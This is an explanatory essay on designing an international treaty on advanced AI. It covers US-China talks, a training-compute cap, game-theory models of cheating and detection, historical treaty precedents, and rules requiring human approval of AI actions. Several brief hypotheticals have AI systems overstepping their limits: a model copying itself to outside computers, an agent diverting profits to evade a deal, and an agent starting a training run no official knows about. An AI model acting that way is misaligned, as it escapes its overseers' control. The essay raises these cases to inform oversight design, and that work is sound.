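# Designing an international treaty on advanced AI: who joins, who may leave, and what humans and AI systems may do under it

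## What a treaty on advanced AI would do, and where talks stand

A treaty on advanced AI would place legal duties on the states that join it, covering the development and use of the most capable AI systems. Published proposals range from a promise to warn other governments of accidents to a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. The case for a treaty rests on two claims. The first is that some of the harms people fear, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control or helping somebody build a biological weapon, would cross borders. The second is that a government that restrains its own companies when other governments don't may lose ground to rivals and gain little safety.

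As of December 2026, no treaty limits how large or capable an AI system may be. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators at the United Nations have a draft text on autonomous weapons.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Most of the rules on making, reading and ending treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980. More than a hundred states have joined it, including China. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but the State Department treats much of it as customary law, meaning law that grows out of the general practice of states and binds them without a signature. The Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a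 protocol or a memorandum counts as a treaty if the states meant it to bind them.

A treaty usually takes effect in four stages. Negotiators first agree on a text. Governments then sign it, which normally signals that they intend to join and creates only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before they decide whether to go ahead. Next, states ratify the treaty, formally accepting its duties. Finally, the treaty enters into force and begins to bind the states that have ratified it. The text normally sets when this happens. If it requires ten ratifications, the treaty binds no one until a tenth state ratifies, and all ten then become parties on the date the text provides. A party is a state, or another body allowed to join, that the treaty legally binds. The treaty cannot impose duties on a non-party without its consent. Parties must carry out their duties in good faith and may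 not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

Each state decides how it ratifies treaties. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties. In the United States, the President may ratify a treaty only after two thirds of the senators present have approved it, which means 67 votes when all hundred attend. The President can avoid that vote by concluding an executive agreement, based on the President's own constitutional authority, an earlier treaty, or an ordinary act of Congress. An executive agreement is equally binding under international law. On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two nuclear arms agreements. President Nixon submitted one, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, and the other, the interim agreement on offensive missiles, to both houses of Congress as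 a joint resolution.

Private companies carry out most of the largest AI projects, whereas governments owned the missiles that earlier treaties limited. A US president could promise another state that no American company will train a model above some size, but in most cases Congress would still have to pass a statute to make the companies obey. An AI treaty may therefore need more than the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

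Governments also make promises that they do not intend to be legally binding, in communiqués, fact sheets and many memoranda of understanding. Breaking one of these promises can make a government less trusted, but it does not breach a treaty. Everything the United States and China have announced on AI so far appears to be of this kind.

### Training runs, chips and agents

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets or changes them. Developers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Data centres hold thousands of the specialised AI chips that do this work. The Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip now used as a yardstick for others, can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. At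 this rate, 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 29,000 days, or a thousand chips 29 days. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times as much.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without instruction at each one. An agent asked to repair a program reads the code, writes a change, tests it and tries again if the test fails. Agents matter to treaty drafters because an agent can start a training run or alter the code that controls one.

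### Participation by states and participation by humans

"Participation" has two easily confused meanings in this field. Diplomats use it to discuss which states must join a treaty, on what terms, and what happens if some stay out. In writing about military or autonomous AI, it refers to the decisions a person must take or approve before a machine may act. A treaty rule that requires this human involvement is a human participation requirement.

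Getting states to join a treaty and keeping humans in control of AI are separate issues. Nearly every state could join a treaty that left all the important decisions to machines. Two states could bind themselves to strict human approval while a third, outside the treaty, let its AI systems run unattended. Both issues have already come up between the United States and China.

### Where talks stand in December 2026

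American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk but reached no binding agreement. Talks resumed in 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit at the time. By the end of the visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the governments had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

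Neither promise limits what anyone may build. As the visit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The statements that followed did not include one either. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs on the countries' fundamental differences, though analysts considered the working-level contacts worthwhile. The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

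The US and Chinese governments described their planned talks in different words. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese text. The mismatch is harmless in a press release, but in a treaty it could let each side argue later that the duties cover different systems.

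The incident channel is just as loose. Berkowitz could not establish which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Chinese commentators saw the same gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people on the Chinese negotiating side, who explained that time had been short in September and that the specifics were meant for November. The resulting article, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists what a working channel would need:

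- a shared definition of a major risk and of a serious loss of control
- a list of the incidents each side must report
- a deadline for reporting them
- agreement on which information to share
- some consequence for a government that fails to report

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had led the preparations, said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Trump afterwards told NBC that both favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant,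 according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which is an aggregator's account and so a weaker source than the wire reports. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, Ng (2026) reported from the summit in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

None of these accounts describes a session of the dialogue. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin about what the dialogue should take up next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as scheduled for November. Officials may have met quietly, or both governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. No definition of an incident, no reporting deadline and no testing arrangement has become public. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in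 Miami.

The most specific result from Shenzhen is an agreement, described by Bessent, that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he describes it in two ways in the same interview: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. Only the first version would clearly cover a drone's choice of a single target. Without a published text, there is no way to tell which version the presidents accepted, or whether they agreed on any wording.

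### The kinds of instrument on offer

The strictest proposal is a ban with inspections. The most developed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The paper sets out a plan and includes draft treaty articles. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor smaller ones, track AI chips and their use, and stop research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to check. People could keep using existing models. The ban would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues think the plan would work technically if states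 adopted it now, but they concede that the political will does not exist. The goal has support well beyond MIRI. In October 2025, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

A framework convention requires much less at the start. States join a general treaty that sets aims, regular meetings and perhaps a scientific body, then negotiate the hard limits in separate treaties called protocols, which each state may join or decline. The model comes from environmental law. The ozone convention of 1985 required little beyond research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation,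 a Canadian think tank, proposed such a convention for AI in 2024. It would let states begin before they agree on much, but binding limits can come too slowly for a field that changes as fast as AI, and important states can stay out of them. The climate convention of 1992 got its first protocol with binding targets five years later, and the United States signed that protocol but never ratified it.

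Under a joint development project, states would build advanced AI together instead of competing. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed one in 2023, called the Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas). Only the consortium would be allowed to develop the most advanced systems, and its members would share the benefits. An earlier precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to hand dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. The Soviet Union refused. Supporters of a joint project like that it gives states a reason to join as well as a reason to hold back their own development. But it shares the difficulties of a ban, because an exclusive project requires prohibiting everyone else from building such systems and carrying out inspections to enforce this. It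 also concentrates a great deal of power in one place.

Some governments want none of these. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control. The United States objects mostly because it wants to stay ahead, and a state that believes its lead keeps it safe sees a cap on everyone as a loss. According to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, and Bessent later argued that the lead of American laboratories is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

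China speaks more favorably of rules but wants them made mainly through the United Nations. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel. Preferring that forum does not commit China to any particular limit.

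### The example treaty

A small invented treaty makes the drafter's choices easier to see. In the example treaty each party promises:

1. to report serious AI incidents to the other parties within 72 hours (the reporting duty);
2. to conduct no training run above 10^24 FLOP, and to allow none on its territory (the training cap);
3. to let no AI system start or redesign the training of a successor unless a named human has approved it (the approval duty).

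The reporting duty is the closest to what Washington and Beijing have already accepted. It adds an obligation and a deadline to a channel that has neither, but the single line above leaves much open, including when the clock starts. Suppose a company discovers on Monday morning that one of its models has copied itself to outside computers, and tells its government on Friday morning, 96 hours later. If the clock starts with the discovery, the state is already a day late when its officials first hear of the incident. The state has until the following Monday if the clock starts when the government is told.

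The training cap of 10^24 FLOP comes from the MIRI draft. It would forbid training GPT-4 again, let alone anything newer, so a country with leading AI companies would give up far more by making this promise than by making either of the other two. The cap's effect also depends on what counts as one run. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, pauses, and then trains it with another 6 × 10^23, the total is 1.2 × 10^24, but neither run exceeds the cap if they are counted separately.

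The approval duty is a human participation requirement, like the rule Bessent described for military operations, but it applies inside the laboratory. Abiri complained in Caixin that the incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and said governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The approval duty applies even earlier, before training begins. It is also the promise that outsiders would find hardest to check. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, whereas a person's approval may leave no trace except a line in a company's own records.

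## Deciding which promises need checking or force

Inspections and penalties are expensive, and they can deter some governments from joining, because a government that would sign a promise without them may refuse one that lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories. A drafter therefore has to decide clause by clause whether they are worthwhile. The decision depends mostly on what a party would gain by breaking the clause, how soon the others would notice, and whether they could still respond by then.

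### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Some promises hold without policing. If two states agree to send incident warnings in the same format over the same line, a state that switches to another format only makes its own warnings harder to read. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Once the parties have settled on a rule, each does best by keeping it as long as the other does too. The drafters' work is to choose the rule and write it clearly.

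A limit on something both sides want is usually a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state gets 3 if both keep the limit and 1 if both ignore it. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by cheating whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a similar distinction in writing on environmental treaties, between "benign" problems, where governments' preferences match, and "malign" ones, where they conflict.

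The training cap could be either kind of problem, depending on what governments believe. Suppose a government values a successful secret training run at 20 and a disaster at −100. If q is the chance of disaster, the expected value of a breach is 20 − 120q, which falls below the 3 it gets from complying once q passes about 14 per cent. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would not want to cheat. It would still want inspections to check that the other side wasn't cheating, even if it saw little need for penalties. But Trump's stated reluctance to accept limits suggests that Washington does not share this view, so a drafter should assume that the cap is a prisoner's dilemma.

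### How late discovery can come

States in a treaty repeatedly choose whether to comply or cheat, so each has something to lose by cheating today. The political scientist Dai notes that this model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s. It can also be used to estimate roughly how quickly others must notice a breach.

Let T be what a state gets in each period while it cheats unnoticed, R what it gets while both sides cooperate, and P what it gets while both are in breach. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one. With d = 0.9, a benefit one period away counts for 0.9 of its value today, and a benefit two periods away for 0.81. Suppose the other side takes L periods to notice a breach and then stops cooperating for good. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news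 about compliance good news about cooperation?*, describe this response, known as the "grim strategy", as the most extreme punishment.

A state that always complies receives R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat receives T for the first L periods and P ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L,

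and rearranging gives the condition

**d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

Slower discovery makes the left side smaller. A bigger prize for cheating makes the right side larger.

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right side is 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the promise holds if cheating is discovered within six periods. Complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if discovered after six periods and 30.9 if discovered after seven. If T rises to 20, the right side becomes 0.895 and the longest tolerable lag is one period. If T is above 21, even one period is too long. In a coordination problem, T is lower than R, so the condition holds however late cheating is discovered.

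The length of a period in calendar time depends on how impatient the government is. The first example allows six years if d is 0.9 per year, but only six months if d is 0.9 per month. A government with the monthly rate values a benefit one year away at only 28 per cent of the same benefit today. Leaders who face an election, or who expect the technology to be unrecognisable in two years, may discount that steeply.

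These lags are also overestimates, because they assume endless punishment. Governments rarely punish forever, since ending cooperation hurts the punisher too. In the first example, the tolerable lag drops from six periods to four if punishment lasts ten periods, and to two if it lasts three. Downs and colleagues found the same trade-off in a model of tariff treaties, with d set at 0.95. Sustaining a 5 per cent tariff cut required two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment could not sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

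### When the cheat wins for good

This assumes that the other side can still hurt the cheat after discovery. But a breach might win a decisive lead, an advantage so large that nothing rivals do afterwards makes much difference. The cheat would then keep some payoff W that the others cannot reduce, instead of falling to P. If W is at least as large as R, cheating beats compliance at every value of d and L. Later punishment cannot deter such a breach, so the others must stop it before it succeeds, which requires them to notice and act in less time than the cheat needs to win.

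Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and that developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site, however, is twelve months. If a state had to build a new site before it could cheat, others would have at least four months to react, provided they spotted the construction at the start.

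If a state already owns the chips, other parties have much less time to stop a breach. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Passing the cap would not by itself give the state a decisive lead, since even GPT-4 was well above it. A run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap, would occupy the same chips for about 290 days, or a million of them for 29. The most important breaches would therefore take weeks or months, and other parties could in principle detect them partway through. But Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving AI under a cap on computation. If so, a state that cheats will need less computation each year to reach a given capability, and the others will have less time to stop it.

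It is uncertain whether any lead in AI would be decisive, and the present American lead has not let Washington dictate terms to Beijing. But the parties' beliefs matter more to the drafter than the truth, because a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle everything will discount any later penalty. Finke assumes that, unless states can switch off each other's computing, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation might keep a state to a promise it would gain little by breaking, but it is weak support for a promise whose breach could end the competition.

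### Sorting the three duties

The reporting duty is almost a coordination problem, but while every party wants to hear about other countries' accidents, it would rather keep its own quiet, because a report may embarrass a company or reveal what its systems can do. The gain from silence is usually small. If T is 3.5 instead of 5, the tolerable lag rises from six periods to fifteen, and many serious incidents would come to light well before that through their effects abroad or employees who talk. Health treaties give some reason for caution. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that critics routinely challenge the reliability of states' reports on their own epidemic readiness, which World Health Organization rules already require, because governments can manipulate them. A state would also be far more tempted to hide an incident in a secret military project than one at a chatbot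 company.

The training cap cannot rest on a promise alone. A party could gain a great deal from a large breach, and if others learned of it only after the run had ended, the model would already exist and its developer could copy it. Parties would need to watch chips and data centres before and during training, and have some way to halt a run.

Outsiders might never notice a breach of the approval duty. If they never do, L is unlimited and d^L falls to zero in the condition above, so any gain from cheating is enough to make a state break the promise. Today the gain may be small, since asking a named person to approve a training run takes little effort. It would grow if AI systems could design their successors much faster than people could review the designs, because each review would then delay the state that insisted on it.

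A government could also break this duty without meaning to, because it acts through agents. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that a deal is worth little if one side cannot show that its AI agents will respect it. In its example, two companies agree to share the profits from advanced AI, but one company's AI agent, told to maximise shareholder value, sends money straight to the shareholders, where the other company cannot reach it. Similarly, a government's AI agent told to improve a model might start a training run that no official knows about. A penalty meant to deter the government would not prevent that.

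| Duty | Gain from breach | When others would notice | Could they still respond? | What the clause needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Usually small; larger for secret military projects | Days to months, for incidents with outside effects | Usually | Clear definitions, a way to ask questions, modest penalties |
| No training run above 10^24 FLOP | Large, and possibly decisive for a very large run | Months ahead if the state must build a new site; perhaps only afterwards if it has the chips | Yes during a long run, perhaps not after it | Checking before and during training, and a means to stop a run |
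| Named human approves successor training | Small now; large if AI systems come to redesign each other quickly | Perhaps never | Not once the successor is trained and copied | Checks inside the laboratory before training starts |

The approval duty is the hardest to check, although it looks like the mildest limit on what a country may build. A drafter can make part of it checkable by tying it to the cap's inspections, so that nobody may start a run large enough to be detected from outside until inspectors have seen the record of approval. Compliance on smaller runs would still have to be taken on trust.

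### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a serious prohibition has no inspectors. Its 189 parties have promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The original British draft included on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it from the final text, along with a ban on research (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspectors, and the US negotiator described the result as a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross 2021). A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto (Article VI, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's copy of the treaty).

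At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The convention entered into force in March 1975, but the work continued at 40 to 50 facilities in breach of it. Seven or eight of the production plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not get an insider's description of the programme until October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain.

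That is a lag of more than fourteen years. With a period of one year and the earlier values of R, P and d, states keep a promise under a fourteen-year lag only if the value of cheating is at most about 3.6, compared with 3 for compliance, and Soviet leaders evidently valued cheating more highly than that.

Discovery did not end the programme either. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials pressed Moscow to close it, without success. Soviet diplomats had to deliver answers they knew to be false. CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, quotes a deputy foreign minister, Victor Karpov, telling the official who brought the Soviet reply in 1990: "I know that none of what is written here is true." President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and Russia agreed to open its military sites,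 but talks on the visits had collapsed by 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg gave this account in 2014. American and European aid to convert former weapons sites to civilian work achieved more than protest, because it gave foreigners access to many of the non-military facilities.

The United States appears to have complied with the same treaty, also without inspection. It had announced the end of its offensive programme in 1969, before the negotiations, so it gave up little by complying. Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme in the two decades after 1971. The same clause was close to a coordination problem for the United States and a prisoner's dilemma for the Soviet Union, so a drafter has to run the test separately for each important party.

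Without inspectors, neither side could easily correct a false belief about the other. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence a false story that the American programme continued in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that the story did not influence their government's decision to cheat. Another government might have believed it and acted on it.

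The drafters of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention may still have been reasonable to leave out inspections. The Soviet Union supported the convention only once inspections were dropped, so the likely alternative was no convention. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits the convention with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than fifty years, but complains that it provides no way to verify compliance. Nobody can test whether it helped prevent a catastrophe, but states have found it very hard to add verification later. They were still negotiating compliance and verification in September 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

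A ban on biological weapons is probably harder to check than a cap on AI training, because a secret weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. The approval duty is more like the weapons ban, since breaches would happen inside buildings with legitimate uses.

### What 224 evaluations found

In a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to measure how well treaties work in general. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders. According to an interview with one of the researchers in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically. The team converted the results to a common scale and compared them across policy areas and types of treaty.

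Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that trade and finance treaties had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime matters did not. Within that second group, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not.

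This may not count against inspections, which are a form of oversight, because the repeated game suggests that oversight would show little effect in treaties that lack penalties. Inspection shortens L, the time before others notice the cheating, while enforcement lowers what the cheat gets afterwards. If no government acts on an inspector's report, the cheat's payoff is the same as if nobody had looked.

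The study covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the bilateral nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, which are probably the closest precedents for an American-Chinese deal on AI. Its finding on enforcement is also a correlation. States may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the penalties would look more effective than they are. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can select willing members and also change what they do, so selection does not prove that treaties are useless, but it does make the size of their effect hard to know.

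What counts as enforcement is somewhat unclear. The study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as an enforcement mechanism alongside fines and legal penalties, while the later brief gives sanctions and expulsion as examples. A treaty may also have had an effect that studies could not measure. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied many treaties too little to tell, and a war or epidemic that a treaty prevented would not appear in the data.

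Studies found larger effects when measuring from a treaty's signature than from its ratification or entry into force. This fits badly with any theory that relies on penalties, which normally apply only once a treaty is in force. Hoffman's team suspects that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. If so, some of a treaty's benefit comes before inspections begin, and the team's study gives better reason to expect little from a security treaty without enforcement than to favor any particular penalty.

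### Whether states comply without coercion

Many international lawyers would object to starting from states' incentives to cheat. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that nobody can prove either that states generally keep treaties or that they break them whenever it suits them. They ask, for example, how one should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They propose assuming that states tend to comply, because this is plausible and more useful to people who have to make treaties work.

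Chayes and Chayes argue that once a treaty is law, officials routinely follow it rather than recalculating the national interest each time, and anyone who proposes an open violation has a hard case to make. States also negotiate the text themselves and need not sign what they dislike. When they fall short, the usual causes are vague wording, lack of money or skill, and changes in circumstances beyond a government's control. The remedy in those cases is to clarify the rule and help the struggling state. Chayes and Chayes regard military and economic sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They would judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable given its purpose, and tolerate some lapses.

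Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply well with treaties, but dispute what follows from this. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals, which may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may sign mainly those that require little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty's "depth" is the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it, and deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat.

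The early nuclear agreements support Downs and colleagues. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels but allowed more submarine missiles, and SALT II left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so compliance with these terms proves little. Later treaties cut much deeper. START reduced strategic warheads by about 40 per cent, and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons. Neither had formal penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that these are awkward cases, but argue that the Soviet system was collapsing and would have changed course anyway. That explanation is less convincing for the missile treaty, signed in 1987, than for START. However, both treaties had extensive inspections, so neither supports relying on a bare promise. Downs and colleagues also admit that their argument "fizzles"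 if prisoner's dilemmas are rarer in international regulation than game theorists think.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, is an example of a deep treaty that went wrong. American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced. Vague wording explains some of the disputes about Pacific bases, but misunderstanding can't explain a battleship that weighed nearly twice its declared weight. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about.

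The two camps are partly describing different clauses. Chayes and Chayes have in mind violators like a state that reports an AI incident on the fourth day because nobody had decided when the 72 hours began, and the remedy is a better definition. The training cap, by contrast, is a deep promise, since it would forbid work that the leading companies already do. Even good compliance with the cap would not be enough. Chayes and Chayes mention that the whale population crashed while members of the whaling convention fully kept to their quotas, because the quotas were too high. As algorithms improve, parties to the example treaty could all stay below 10^24 FLOP and still train the kind of system they had set out to prevent.

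## Writing a rule that a human must decide

The example treaty's approval duty forbids any AI system to start or redesign the training of a successor unless a named human has approved it. A company could comply by having one junior employee approve requests by pressing a button. If 5,000 requests arrive in an eight-hour shift, the employee has 5.76 seconds for each, and an inspector would find 5,000 approvals by a named human and no breach. To prevent this, a drafter has to specify which decision needs approval, who makes it, what that person does, how much time and information they have, and what record is kept.

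### From the decision to the record

A rule can apply to a single event, such as starting a training run, or to a broad activity, such as a "military operation". Single events are easier to define, but the important choices may come earlier. An officer who approves strikes from a list that software compiled did not decide which targets to put on it. Similarly, by the time somebody approves a training run, AI agents may already have chosen its data, design and objective. The word "redesign" in the example treaty is meant to cover those earlier choices, but it could cover anything from a new training objective to a corrected typing error.

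The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusually specific about who must review a decision. When software identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Governments may waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. It can be hard to find one person with both competence and authority. A minister can answer for a decision but probably can't read the code, while an engineer who can read it may work for a manager who wants the run to start soon. A treaty could therefore require that reviewers do not report to the head of the project and that their pay does not depend on its launch date.

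A rule can have a human initiate, approve, veto or supervise an AI system's actions. If a human must initiate, the system does nothing until somebody asks. Under an approval rule, it proposes an action and waits. Under a veto rule, it goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. Under a supervision rule, a human watches it work and can step in. These rules differ most when the human is busy. Suppose the system makes 200 proposals in a day and the reviewer gets through 48. The other 152 wait under an approval rule but go ahead without review under a veto rule.

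A person who spends ten minutes on each request can review 48 in an eight-hour day, so reviewing 5,000 requests in a day would take 105 people. A treaty can set a minimum time for each review or a maximum number of reviews per person per day. The maximum is probably better, because a bored reviewer can wait for a timer to run out. Information matters as much as time. A reviewer who sees only a summary written by the AI system that made the request is judging the summary, not the request. The clause should give reviewers the code and test results, and time to question the people who know the project.

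The record should show who decided, when, what information they had and why they decided as they did. It should include refusals, since 5,000 approvals and no refusals could indicate to an inspector that human approval was a formality. Checking whether the record is genuine is a problem for verification.

### The draft text on autonomous weapons

The longest international effort to write such a rule concerns weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. It takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts has worked through successive drafts of what an agreement might contain. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records only provisional agreement. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

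Its central sentence is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law, especially international humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs armed conflict. "Context-appropriate" settles very little by itself, so most of the substance is in five measures that states "should" take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
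- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- make sure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
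- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

None of these measures requires a human to approve each attack. The human mostly decides beforehand, by setting limits. An officer might send out drones to attack armoured vehicles in an area of ten by ten kilometres, for two hours, with at most six engagements. The drones could then choose the six vehicles themselves, but would need new orders to attack a seventh. The draft contains no numbers, so how much control a human keeps depends on the figures each army chooses. An officer who allowed 600 engagements over two weeks would also meet the requirement to set limits.

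The rule on mission parameters comes closest to the approval duty, because it stops a machine from widening its own permissions. Its weak point is the word "significantly". If a drone told to attack tanks begins to attack lorries that tow guns, its operators may call this a refinement of the mission, while the other side calls it a new one. The deactivation measure is loose because its "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it destroys itself after half an hour.

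Under other provisions of the draft, states should train operators, test the weapons in realistic conditions and provide interfaces that people can understand. They should also prevent, "as much as possible", automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it. The draft sets no minimum rank and no limit on how many weapons one operator may oversee. It doesn't require logs of individual decisions, although states must investigate incidents that may have been unlawful.

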